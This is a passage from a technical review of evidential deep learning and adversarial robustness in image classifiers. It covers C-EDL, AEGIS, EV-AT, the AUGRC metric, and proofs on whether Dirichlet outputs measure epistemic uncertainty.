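Here is an example with three classes and two copies. Each copy gives evidence of 8 to one class and none to the others.

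| Step | Copies agree | Copies disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, first copy | 9, 1, 1 | 9, 1, 1 |
| Parameters, second copy | 9, 1, 1 | 1, 9, 1 |
| Average parameters | 9, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 1 |
| C_intra | 0 | 0.53 |
| C_inter | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Combined conflict C | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Scaling factor | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Uncertainty mass before scaling | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Uncertainty mass after scaling | 0.29 | 0.42 |

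Agreement barely changes the output, while disagreement raises the uncertainty mass by more than half. When there is disagreement, the scaling also lowers the third class's parameter to 0.64, which implies negative evidence. The result is then no longer a valid belief function, although it can still rank pictures by uncertainty.

Barker and colleagues prove that C stays between 0 and 1 and never falls as either kind of conflict grows. The proof assumes that a standard deviation never exceeds the mean, but the ratio of the two can approach 2 if only one of five copies gives evidence for a class. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem only describes how C responds to conflict and doesn't limit how an attacker can manipulate it.

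### What C-EDL was tested against

The tests used a small network similar to LeNet and six pairs of datasets, one familiar and one unfamiliar in each pair. For each method, Barker and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated the two sets in validation data, then counted how many pictures the system accepted. The attack was PGD with a Euclidean budget of 1.0 for the networks trained on MNIST and 0.1 for the others. "Smoothing" is the median smoothing of Kopetzki and colleagues, and "averaging" is C-EDL without the conflict adjustment. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, EMNIST handwritten letters and SVHN house numbers. All figures are percentages.

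| Familiar / unfamiliar | Clean accepted, ordinary | Clean accepted, C-EDL | Attacked accepted, ordinary | Attacked accepted, smoothing | Attacked accepted, averaging | Attacked accepted, C-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 96.61 | 94.18 | 52.21 | 48.80 | 16.43 | 15.51 |
| MNIST / KMNIST | 95.42 | 92.42 | 20.88 | 14.96 | 4.20 | 3.01 |
| MNIST / EMNIST | 92.73 | 89.89 | 7.81 | 6.60 | 1.47 | 1.41 |
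| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 67.34 | 54.70 | 20.00 | 3.32 | 2.35 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 63.33 | 53.18 | 14.02 | 7.73 | 5.46 | 3.17 |
| Flowers / weeds | 63.67 | 47.50 | 13.57 | 11.56 | 6.94 | 1.93 |

C-EDL accepted far fewer attacked pictures than the ordinary evidential network on every pair. Most of the reduction came from averaging over the copies, except on the flower pictures, where the conflict adjustment contributed nearly as much.

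C-EDL also rejected more clean pictures, and the increase was large on colour photographs. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN, median smoothing reduced the accepted attacks to 3.32% while accepting 65.57% of clean pictures. C-EDL accepted two percentage points fewer attacks than median smoothing, but also 11 points fewer clean pictures. On the flowers, R-EDL, which changes only the evidential training, accepted 1.25% of attacked pictures and 64.78% of clean ones, both better than C-EDL's results.

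The CIFAR-10 budget is only a fifth of the usual 0.5, so these attacks were weak by the standards of the field.

The attacked pictures also seem to come from the unfamiliar sets. The ordinary MNIST network accepted between 8% and 52% of them depending on the unfamiliar set, and the share rose with the attack budget. The variation between sets would be strange if the attacker had always started from MNIST digits. If so, the results show how hard it is to make a picture of a shirt pass for a digit, but not how often C-EDL flags a digit that an attack has turned into another digit.

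*Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2026), the version published at ICLR, reports the same headline reductions, up to about 90% for attacked pictures and 55% for unfamiliar ones. In their conference slides, Barker and colleagues also report AUC-ROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For MNIST with Fashion-MNIST, the AUC-ROC for telling attacked pictures from clean ones rose from 96.6 to 98.3. This gain is much smaller than the fall from 52% to 16% suggests, so part of that fall probably reflects where the thresholds lay.

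None of the attacks that Barker and colleagues describe targeted the conflict score. Besides PGD, they used FGSM, which doesn't take the altered copies into account, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They class the noise as a non-gradient attack, but unlike Square Attack, it doesn't search for a weakness.

An attacker who knew about C-EDL could apply the same random changes to the picture at every step and follow the gradient of the average output. This would take about five times as much computation. If the attack made all the copies agree on the same wrong class, C-EDL would treat the picture like the first case in the example and leave its evidence almost untouched. The published tests don't address whether a small perturbation can survive such mild rotations and shifts.

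### A detector that learns what attacks look like

C-EDL looks for instability without being told what an attack is. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, combine a similar idea with a detector trained on known attacks. Their system has three stages:

1. A discriminator sorts each picture into one of six categories: clean, FGSM, PGD, patch, functional or geometric. (A patch attack changes one small region as much as it likes, a functional attack alters properties such as texture, and a geometric attack rotates or warps the picture.) The discriminator is the half of a generative adversarial network that normally learns to tell real pictures from generated ones.
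2. The system makes altered copies of the picture, runs the protected classifier on them and computes five measures of instability, such as how often the label changes.
3. An evidential network turns these five numbers into a Dirichlet distribution over the same six categories.

The evidential output therefore comes from the detector, not from the classifier it protects. Its uncertainty is about which type of attack, if any, the system faces.

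On TinyImageNet, AEGIS had an accuracy of 90.7% and an AUC-ROC of 92.1. It was tested on the same five kinds of attack that its discriminator was trained on, which is easier than detecting a new kind. Prior networks were also trained on attacked inputs, but they were then tested on attacks that were stronger than FGSM and designed to account for the networks' uncertainty.

Boughdiri and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target model's architecture, weights and gradients. Such an attacker may not know the detector, and the paper lists previously unseen kinds of adaptive attack as a remaining risk.

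An attacker who targets the whole system will have to get around gradient masking. Some of the instability measures count label changes, and almost no tiny change to the picture alters the count, so its gradient is zero. The attacker would need a smooth substitute, such as the average probability of the wrong class over the copies.

### A class for "none of the above"

A simpler way to let a classifier reject inputs is to add an extra class. A ten-class network gets an eleventh output, meaning "none of the above", and the system rejects an input when that output scores highest. The extra output resembles the uncertainty mass of an evidential network, but it is scored against the other classes as a possible label.

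Jatho, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, examined how adding an extra class to a classifier defeats seven existing attacks on image classifiers and one on text classifiers, then adapted the attacks accordingly. They conclude that adding the class does not by itself solve the problem of adversarial attacks.

It is easy to see how an unadapted attack could go wrong. An ordinary attack lowers the probability of the true class and doesn't care where that probability goes. If "none of the above" is the easiest place to send it, the loss rises, the label changes and the attack appears to have worked, but the system has rejected the picture. The defence looks strong because the attacker was pursuing the wrong goal. To correct this for an attack towards a wrong class w, one could maximise

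z_w − max(z_true, z_none)

where the z values are raw scores. This difference becomes positive only when w beats both the true class and the refusal.

Tests of evidential networks that can decline to answer must use attacks designed to increase the evidence for a wrong class as well as reduce the evidence for the true one.

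## Adding evidential outputs to adversarial training

Adversarial training makes networks more robust but doesn't directly train them to be uncertain when they fail. Evidential networks estimate uncertainty but fail under PGD attacks, so it makes sense to try combining the two. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt propose evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) and compare it with six other kinds of adversarial training. EV-AT trains a network to output almost the same evidence for an attacked image as for the clean one, whereas Malinin and Gales had trained networks to be uncertain about attacked images.

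### The loss and the attack

EV-AT uses the Dirichlet parameters αₖ = eₖ + 1 of the 2018 method but works with their logarithms, ηₖ = log αₖ. The training loss is

L = L_EV(α, y) + β · D(η, η′)

Here η comes from the clean picture, η′ from the attacked one, and y is the true class. The first term trains the network to classify clean pictures:

L_EV = log S − log α_y + λ · KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) )

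The KL term, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, penalizes only evidence for wrong classes, because α̃ leaves out the true class's evidence. Its weight λ rises gradually to 0.1, a tenth of the final weight they used.

The second term, D, measures how far the attack moves the log parameters, and β = 20 sets its weight. For D, Sournac and colleagues use the improved Kullback–Leibler divergence (IKL), which Cui, Tian and colleagues introduced in 2024 for softmax networks.

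The training attack runs PGD from a random starting point, but maximises D instead of a classification loss. It does not use the true label, and searches for the permitted image whose evidence differs most from the clean image's, even if the predicted label stays the same. Training then lowers D on that image.

Sournac and colleagues justify the logarithms with a short proof. If each ηₖ changes by at most ρ, then each parameter and the sum S of the parameters change by at most a factor of exp(ρ), and each predicted probability changes by at most a factor of exp(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, these limits are about 11% and 22%. The proof doesn't give a value of ρ for any test image, because training only lowers the average of D on training images.

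EV-AT also uses adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). At each training step, AWP shifts the network's weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, then computes the update at the shifted weights. This tends to produce networks that generalise better under attack.

### Six methods for comparison

The comparison methods all train on attacked pictures:

- **AT** is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.
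- **TRADES** applies cross-entropy to the clean picture and adds the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions.
- **AT-AWP** and **TRADES-AWP** add weight perturbation to these two methods.
- **IKL-AT** replaces the KL divergence in TRADES with IKL and also uses weight perturbation.
- **TRADES-EMFF** adds several Dirichlet outputs to TRADES.

IKL-AT is the method most similar to EV-AT. It uses the same learning rate, weight perturbation, β and IKL settings, but has a softmax output and ordinary cross-entropy loss. Any difference in their results should therefore come from EV-AT's evidential output and its loss.

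Sournac and colleagues trained each method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two networks, WideResNet-34-10 and the smaller PreActResNet-18. For data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images, they used a basic scheme, Cutout (which masks part of the image), AutoAugment and AugMix. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds and tested mainly with AutoAttack at a max-norm budget of 8/255.

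### Counting undetected errors

A system that can decline to answer can avoid an undetected error either by classifying the picture correctly or by declining when its uncertainty is high. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed a score that accounts for both, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC).

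Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts. The generalized risk is the number of wrong predictions it accepts, divided by the number of all predictions, including those it rejects. AUGRC is the average of this risk as coverage goes from 0 to 100%, so lower is better. An older score, AURC, divides by the number of accepted predictions instead, so one confident mistake can dominate the score when the system accepts few predictions. Traub and colleagues show that AURC can get worse even when the classifier or the ranking has improved.

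For ordinary right-or-wrong errors, AUGRC depends on only two numbers:

AUGRC = r · [ (1 − r)(1 − A) + r/2 ]

Here r is the error rate and A is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction looks less certain than a randomly chosen correct one. A wrong prediction counts at every coverage level at which the system accepts it, and the share of such levels equals the share of predictions that look less certain than it does. On average, a wrong prediction looks more certain than a fraction 1 − A of the correct predictions and half of the wrong ones.

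With a perfect ranking, A is 1 and AUGRC falls to r²/2, so any excess over r²/2 comes from ranking errors. A random ranking gives r/2.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The next table gives results for WideResNet-34-10 with basic augmentation. The last two columns split the AUGRC under attack into the minimum possible at that error rate and the excess due to imperfect ranking. All figures are percentages.

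| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Clean AUGRC | Attacked AUGRC | Minimum, r²/2 | Excess from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.11 | 51.63 | 2.79 | 12.32 | 11.70 | 0.62 |
| AT-AWP | 85.28 | 53.57 | 2.96 | 11.64 | 10.78 | 0.86 |
| TRADES | 84.53 | 52.92 | 3.83 | 12.82 | 11.08 | 1.74 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.89 | 55.85 | 3.58 | 11.26 | 9.75 | 1.51 |
| IKL-AT | 85.04 | 56.18 | 3.48 | 11.27 | 9.60 | 1.67 |
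| TRADES-EMFF | 84.97 | 50.35 | 3.67 | 14.03 | 12.33 | 1.70 |
| EV-AT | 88.16 | 55.38 | 2.20 | 10.70 | 9.95 | 0.75 |

EV-AT is slightly less robust than IKL-AT here, but its accuracy on clean images is three points higher. Its higher error rate under attack raises its AUGRC by 0.35 points relative to IKL-AT, but its better ranking of errors lowers it by 0.92.

Robust accuracy was about level with the other augmentations too. EV-AT scored 56.49% with Cutout, 55.86% with AutoAugment and about 55.9% with AugMix, compared with 56.39%, 55.91% and 55.38% for the best rival. On this network, EV-AT mostly improved clean accuracy, which was three to five points higher than IKL-AT's with every augmentation, although Sournac and colleagues write that it improves adversarial robustness. All of these methods score well below the leading CIFAR-10 robust accuracies of over 70%, which larger networks reach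 with extra training images.

EV-AT's robust accuracy shows no sign of coming from masked gradients. With basic augmentation, its accuracy falls from 58.97% under 20-step PGD to 55.38% under AutoAttack. IKL-AT's accuracy falls by almost the same amount, from 59.62% to 56.18%.

Plain AT has the smallest excess from ranking in the table, although it has no Dirichlet outputs or other explicit treatment of uncertainty. Its AUROC, averaged over clean and attacked pictures, was also higher than EV-AT's with three of the four augmentations (91.5 compared with 89.7 for Cutout, for example). EV-AT has the lower AUGRC because it makes fewer errors. EV-AT's ranking is clearly better than that of IKL-AT and the TRADES methods, which all make clean and attacked predictions agree, but an ordinary softmax network can match it.

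### A harder test of the ranking

The AUROC figures under AutoAttack are surprisingly high. EV-AT scores 96.98 on attacked images and 85.68 on clean ones, as if the attack had made the model's errors easier to detect.

The likely cause is that AutoAttack's standard software returns the original picture when none of its attacks changes the label. The correct predictions in the test are therefore on clean pictures and the wrong ones on attacked pictures, which makes them easier to tell apart by their uncertainty scores. PGD, in contrast, alters every picture, and its perturbations can make a network less certain even when the label doesn't change.

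Under 20-step PGD with basic augmentation, EV-AT has an AUROC of 79.09, compared with 77.62 for IKL-AT. Its advantage nearly disappears in AUGRC under attack, where lower is better (13.48 against about 13.54). EV-AT's AUGRC advantage is larger with Cutout (12.69 against 13.99) and AutoAugment (12.56 against 13.24).

A system with a high AUROC can still be of little use if some of its errors are very confident. With AugMix, IKL-AT had an AUROC of 90.62 under AutoAttack, but it could answer only 23% of the images if at most 5% of its answers were allowed to be wrong. A perfect ranking would have let it answer about 58%. Under the same limit, TRADES-AWP could answer 26% and TRADES-EMFF 18%. Sournac and colleagues plot a higher share for EV-AT.

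All of these attacks try to change the predicted label. Sournac and colleagues trained EV-AT on attacks against its evidence, but they did not test any of the networks with an attack on the uncertainty score, such as the PGD+ attack that Feng and colleagues used on Bayesian networks. An attacker who first changes the label and then uses the remaining steps to raise the network's confidence could do more damage than these figures indicate.

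### Other networks and datasets

The table below shows AUGRC averaged over clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack. Each cell lists EV-AT's score, then that of the best competing method.

| Dataset and network | Basic | Cutout | AutoAugment | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 6.45 / 7.30 | 6.53 / 7.37 | 6.34 / 7.46 | 6.75 / 7.93 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 8.38 / 9.25 | 8.93 / 8.84 | 8.90 / 8.69 | 9.19 / 9.49 |
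| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 18.02 / 17.52 | 16.96 / 17.95 | 16.70 / 17.09 | 17.93 / 18.01 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 19.21 / 20.23 | 19.61 / 20.93 | 19.65 / 20.29 | 19.94 / 21.11 |

EV-AT has the better average in 13 of the 16 comparisons. It has the worse average in the other three, two of which are against plain AT on the smaller network with CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-100 with the larger network, EV-AT has a weakness that can't be seen in the averages. With basic augmentation, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 27.83%, about three points below IKL-AT's 30.77%. On the attacked pictures alone, IKL-AT had the lower AUGRC with three of the four augmentations. EV-AT's better average in this setting comes from the clean pictures.

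Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT and IKL-AT in two other settings. On Tiny-ImageNet with PreActResNet-18 and Cutout, EV-AT scored 54.15% on clean images and 18.95% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.12% and 18.46% for IKL-AT. Against Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 0.5, EV-AT's average of clean and robust accuracy was 82.96%, compared with 81.37% for IKL-AT. An EV-AT training epoch takes under 3% longer than an IKL-AT one, and a prediction still needs only one pass through the network.

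### TRADES-EMFF

Like EV-AT, evidence-based multi-feature fusion (EMFF) has Dirichlet outputs. Wang, Xu and colleagues published it in 2025 to improve adversarial robustness. According to Sournac and colleagues, the version built on TRADES keeps the usual softmax scores and adds a Dirichlet output for each of several sets of features, plus one that fuses them. The training attack is the same as in TRADES and doesn't target the evidence.

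In this benchmark, the added outputs did not improve robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, TRADES-EMFF had a robust accuracy of 50.35% with basic augmentation, 51.81% with Cutout and 51.23% with AutoAugment, while plain TRADES had 52.92%, 53.28% and 52.76%. With AugMix, TRADES varied too much between seeds for a useful comparison. TRADES-EMFF did better on clean images, and its 88.90% with AutoAugment was the highest clean accuracy of any method on this dataset.

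These figures come from a paper proposing a competing method, and its TRADES-EMFF runs did not use weight perturbation. Without weight perturbation, EV-AT's robust accuracy with AugMix falls from 56.15% to 49.97%, nearly the same as TRADES-EMFF's 49.90%. Its average AUGRC rises from 6.67 to 8.21, slightly worse than the 7.93 of plain AT, which also lacks weight perturbation. EV-AT's advantage therefore depends on weight perturbation, which is unrelated to its evidential outputs.

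*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers classifiers that combine several views of the same object. The method uses evidence to separate each view's features into clean and adversarial parts and to set how much attention each view gets. As in TRADES-EMFF, the network uses evidence both to combine features and to report uncertainty.

### What the evidential loss adds

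The main part of EV-AT's loss on clean images is ordinary cross-entropy in another notation. Sournac and colleagues define it as the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. That average is the predicted probability p̂_y = α_y / S, so the loss log S − log α_y equals the cross-entropy −log p̂_y, as in the PGD attacks on Dirichlet networks. Since exp(ηₖ) = αₖ, the predicted probabilities p̂ are also the softmax of η, and an EV-AT network is equivalent to a softmax network whose logits are log(1 + eₖ). Multiplying every αₖ by ten would make the Dirichlet distribution much narrower without changing this part of the loss.

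The exact formula they used is somewhat uncertain, because their list of training settings names the loss as the *expected* negative log-likelihood, which takes the logarithm before averaging. That version does depend on the total evidence, but only weakly when there is a lot of it. With ten classes, evidence of 40 for the true class and none for the others, it gives 0.201, compared with 0.198 for the formula above. With no evidence, the values are 2.83 and 2.30.

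Sournac and colleagues replaced the whole evidential loss with cross-entropy to see what the evidential loss contributed. The table shows this and other changes to EV-AT, all on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10 and AugMix. The last two columns are averages over clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack.

| Version of EV-AT | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average accuracy | Average AUGRC |
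|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.88 | 56.15 | 71.51 | 6.67 |
| Cross-entropy in place of L_EV | 83.89 | 55.23 | 69.56 | 7.88 |
| Squared distance in place of IKL | 84.73 | 54.89 | 69.81 | 7.64 |
| Training attack on cross-entropy | 87.62 | 54.89 | 71.26 | 6.38 |
| No weight perturbation | 86.95 | 49.97 | 68.46 | 8.21 |
| No alignment (β = 0) | 39.25 | 0.96 | 20.11 | 37.67 |

With cross-entropy, the results are close to those of IKL-AT, the method most similar to EV-AT, which had an average accuracy of 69.11% and an average AUGRC of 8.46 with the same augmentation. The evidential loss therefore accounts for most of EV-AT's improvement over IKL-AT. The evidential loss adds three points of clean accuracy but less than one point of robust accuracy.

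Since L_EV already contains cross-entropy, the replacement mainly removes the penalty on evidence for wrong classes, assuming that the other version applies cross-entropy to the same scores, η. The penalty is therefore the most likely source of the gain. When Sournac and colleagues varied its weight, heavier penalties improved the uncertainty scores on clean images and on images with common corruptions such as noise and blur, but robust accuracy was best at intermediate weights. A softmax network with scores of this form could use the same penalty as a regulariser, without any reference to belief or ignorance.

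Training on attacks against the evidence seems to matter less. When the training attack raised ordinary cross-entropy instead of D, robust accuracy fell by 1.3 points, but uncertainty ranking improved, with average AUGRC falling from 6.67 to 6.38.

### The unused Dirichlet strength

Only the strength S distinguishes a tie between well-supported classes from a lack of evidence. But Sournac and colleagues base their rejection rule on the entropy of p̂, which doesn't depend on S, so the rule can't distinguish the two cases. A softmax network with the same probabilities would make the same decisions.

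The main results for EV-AT appear to have used a score other than entropy. In the supplement, Sournac and colleagues repeat part of the benchmark using entropy for every method. The clean AUGRC of all six rivals does not change, but EV-AT's rises from 2.64 to 2.85 with Cutout and from 2.78 to 3.00 with AugMix. If the original score was based on S, then using S instead of entropy lowered EV-AT's clean AUGRC by about 0.2 points, around a tenth of its lead over IKL-AT.

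When every method uses entropy, EV-AT still has the best (lowest) average over clean images and those attacked with 100-step PGD. It scores 7.99 with Cutout, compared with 8.49 for TRADES-AWP and 9.39 for IKL-AT. On the attacked images alone, it leads TRADES-AWP only slightly, with 13.14 against 13.41.

The alignment term may not protect S either. Cui and colleagues built IKL from softmax probabilities and the differences between pairs of raw scores. If EV-AT uses it unchanged, adding the same amount to every ηₖ doesn't change D. Suppose a clean image gets a parameter of 41 for one class and 1 for each of the other nine, so S = 50 and the uncertainty mass is 0.2. An attack that doubled every parameter would reduce the uncertainty mass to 0.1 without increasing D. The squared distance between the two sets of log parameters would increase, but it did worse than IKL in the tests. So a more stable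 Dirichlet strength probably wasn't what improved EV-AT's ranking.

### When a network stops learning

EV-AT's average accuracy fell to 20.11% without the alignment term. Sournac and colleagues conclude that the evidential loss alone isn't robust and that alignment is essential.

The 20.11% average for the run without alignment combines 39.25% clean accuracy with 0.96% under AutoAttack, according to the supplement. The evidential network that Kopetzki and colleagues tested classified nearly 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The run without alignment therefore failed to learn the basic task, and we can learn little from it about how robust a properly trained evidential network is.

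A known problem with evidential losses could explain such a failure. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, prove that a network learns nothing from a training image if it assigns no evidence to any class, because of the layer that keeps evidence from being negative. A ReLU has a slope of zero for negative raw scores, and the slopes of the smoother alternatives, softplus and the exponential, approach zero as the evidence does.

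For the loss log S − log α_y and an exponential output layer, the gradient for the true class's raw score is

(1/S − 1/α_y) · (α_y − 1)

With 100 classes and an evidence of 0.01 for each, S is 101 and the gradient is about −0.0098. A softmax network that gave every class the same score would have a gradient of −0.99. The evidential network's gradient is therefore about a hundredth as large on the images it most needs to learn from, where it has almost no evidence for any class.

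The choice of output layer can determine whether training works. In Pandey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, evidential networks with a ReLU output averaged 19.50% accuracy over three runs, while those with an exponential output reached 95.24%.

The penalty on evidence for wrong classes makes the problem worse because it removes misleading evidence without adding evidence for the true class, so it can push hard images into the region where learning stops. On CIFAR-100 without attacks, a penalty weight of 1 reduced an evidential network's accuracy to 34.3%.

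But removing the penalty damages the uncertainty estimates. Pandey and colleagues attacked CIFAR-100 networks with FGSM and found that, without the penalty, the uncertainty mass stayed low as the attack grew stronger. Heavier penalties raised it but lowered accuracy. This gives some support to the objection that Kopetzki and colleagues should have included the penalty in their tests, although the networks in those tests looked better at flagging FGSM attacks than PGD attacks.

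Adversarial training runs into the same conflict, because attacked images are harder to classify and the network is therefore more likely to assign them no evidence. Pandey and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100 against FGSM attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.05, using penalty weights of 0.1 and 1. Both networks did poorly on attacked test images, and they concluded that adversarial training "becomes ineffective".

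Their remedy is an extra loss term that pushes up the true class's raw score o_y whenever it is negative:

L_cor = −(K/S) · o_y

The factor K/S is the uncertainty mass, which is held fixed as a weight when computing the gradient. The term therefore has the most effect when the network has no evidence, and less as evidence accumulates. In the example with 100 classes, it adds −0.99 to the gradient, which makes the gradient roughly as strong as in a softmax network. With this term, adversarial training worked again, and accuracy on clean images with a penalty weight of 1 rose from 34.3% to about 70%. The adversarial training results cover only FGSM, so they show that the networks can learn from attacked images but not that the networks withstand stronger attacks.

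EV-AT trains successfully on CIFAR-100 with a maximum penalty weight of 0.1, the lower of the two weights that failed for Pandey and colleagues. This may be because EV-AT applies the evidential loss only to clean pictures, which are easier to learn. The network is then trained to match its evidence for the attacked picture to the evidence it already produces for the clean one.

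## Whether the outputs measure lack of knowledge

If evidential and belief-function networks resist attacks because they model uncertainty, their outputs must track epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from lack of knowledge. Researchers can test this without attacking the networks. The uncertainty score should be high where a network has learned from little relevant data, and it should fall as the training set grows. A score that behaves otherwise may still be useful, but it can't support the claim that a network resists attacks because it models epistemic uncertainty.

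### What a loss on labels rewards

A Dirichlet network outputs a distribution over probability vectors, known as a second-order distribution, but its training data contain only labels. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) asked whether minimising a loss on labels can still train a network to represent its uncertainty faithfully. They set two conditions for repeated coin tosses. The uncertainty should shrink on average as tosses accumulate, and with unlimited tosses the distribution should converge to the coin's true bias.

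Suppose 3 of 4 tosses have come up heads. A network that has to describe this coin outputs a Dirichlet distribution over two classes with a mean of 0.75 for heads and a strength of S. Sensoy and colleagues' squared-error loss, without its penalty, then has an average over the four tosses of

0.375 · (1 + 1/(S + 1))

This falls as S grows, so the best output has infinite strength. After only four tosses, the loss is lowest when the output puts all its probability on a bias of exactly 0.75. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same happens with any convex loss averaged over the second-order distribution, including cross-entropy.

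The usual remedy is a penalty, with weight λ, on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the flat distribution. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the best output when this penalty is added to averaged cross-entropy:

αₖ = 1 + ηₖ / λ

Here ηₖ is the true probability of class k or, for a fixed list of tosses, its observed share. The number of tosses doesn't appear. The table compares the resulting uncertainty mass, 2/S, with that of a Bayesian observer who initially considers every bias equally likely.

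| Tosses (heads) | Bayesian observer | No penalty | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (3) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 40 (30) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 4,000 (3,000) | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The loss is an average over examples, so copying the list of four tosses a thousand times does not change the loss for any possible output, and the best output stays the same. A person who had really watched 4,000 tosses would know far more. The Bayesian observer's prior counts only once, so the data eventually outweigh it, whereas the network's loss applies the penalty again for every example. This argument also covers the full 2018 loss, whose penalty leaves out the evidence for the true class.

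With ten classes and λ = 0.01, the best output has a strength of 110 on every familiar picture. Malinin and Gales set the same target by hand for clean images, and Shen and colleagues prove that the two ways of training are equivalent on familiar data. In both, the designer sets the level of certainty, either directly or through λ, rather than deriving it from the data.

A simulation in the 2022 paper seems to contradict this. With a penalty weight of 1, the entropy of the best output fell from 9.6 bits to 3.2 as the number of tosses of a fair coin rose from 10 to 100,000. But for weights of 0.1 and above, the figures closely match a loss whose penalty counts only once for the whole data set. Under that loss, the entropy should eventually fall by 1.66 bits with every tenfold increase in data. The simulation therefore seems to describe the Bayesian observer better than it describes a network.

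Shen and colleagues point out that two of the proofs also wrongly treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point as 0 instead of minus infinity. This invalidates one theorem, on penalties that are too weak. The main conclusion still holds in a stronger form, since the formula above implies that uncertainty never vanishes for any positive λ.

### No better loss to be found

One might hope that some other loss on labels would do better. Take Hüllermeier and Waegeman's two observers, one who knows that a coin is fair and one who considers every bias equally likely. Both expect heads half the time. If reporting a distribution Q costs L(Q, heads) when the coin lands heads and L(Q, tails) when it lands tails, then both observers expect to pay

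½ · L(Q, heads) + ½ · L(Q, tails)

Whichever report has the lowest expected loss for one also has the lowest for the other. Their beliefs differ, so no loss of this form can make reporting those beliefs truthfully the single best choice for both.

*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) develops a general theory of this problem. The theorem as printed states that under certain conditions a truthful report can't even tie for best, which seems too strong. With two classes, squared error applied to the mean prediction meets one set of those conditions, yet the truthful report ties for best with every other report that has the same mean. But a tie still provides no incentive to report truthfully, so the practical conclusion stands.

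Bengs and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of suitable data. Learning a distribution over probabilities in the ordinary statistical way would require a sample of probabilities, which cannot exist because each picture is assumed to have only one true probability vector. They infer that learning at this level needs a prior. Shen and colleagues instead propose training a Dirichlet network to match the spread of predictions from several trained networks. The theorem doesn't apply to this method because the target is no longer a label.

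### Tests against retrained networks

Theorems about the best possible outputs don't settle how real networks behave, since training may stop well short of the optimum. Experiments on real networks need a reference to compare the reported uncertainty with. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference distribution, obtained by drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source, training an ordinary network on each, and recording how much their predictions for a given input vary. This captures how far a prediction depends on which data happened to be available, though the paper doesn't call it the one true measure of ignorance.

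Their main test used a problem small enough to repeat 100 times. Each training input was a number x between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of class 1 was 0.5 + 0.4 · sin(2πx). They trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and examined the predictions for x between 0 and 1, so half of the range contained no training data.

Networks trained on averaged cross-entropy without a penalty produced uncertainty estimates near zero, as the theory predicts. Their Dirichlet parameters were still growing when the researchers extended training to as many as 15,000 passes through the data. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened the intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, most of all where there were no data. Other values of λ, up to 0.5, did not bring the intervals much closer to it.

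They also tested losses that average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Such a loss depends only on the mean prediction, so many Dirichlet distributions fit equally well. In 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples, networks trained this way without a penalty had very different parameters. The loss for evidential adversarial training appears to be of this kind, so little besides its penalty would determine the Dirichlet strength.

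Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget", a fixed total that the network spreads over the training examples. Changing λ changes this total even if the evidence stays the same.

Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained several Dirichlet networks, including prior and posterior networks, on increasingly large samples of real data and measured epistemic uncertainty as the average mutual information on a held-out test set. Accuracy rose with sample size, but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed nearly constant. The reported aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although it should be a fixed property of the data.

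### The case for a score that only ranks

A defender of evidential networks can accept all this and reply that few applications need the exact value of the uncertainty score. Detecting unfamiliar pictures, or choosing which examples to label next, only requires comparing scores between inputs. Jürgens and colleagues make this point themselves, count robustness to attacks among such tasks, and suggest that this is why evidential networks often do well on them. Pandey and colleagues add that the networks are designed to be highly uncertain near class boundaries and far from the training data, to prevent overconfident mistakes.

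The way Dirichlet networks are trained is a plausible explanation for the ranking. Shen and colleagues compare these networks with energy-based detectors, which are ordinary classifiers trained so that the sum of their exponentiated scores is large on familiar pictures and small on unfamiliar ones. Dirichlet training also pushes the total evidence towards a large fixed value on familiar pictures. It does less to raise the total on other pictures, so the total tends to be lower there.

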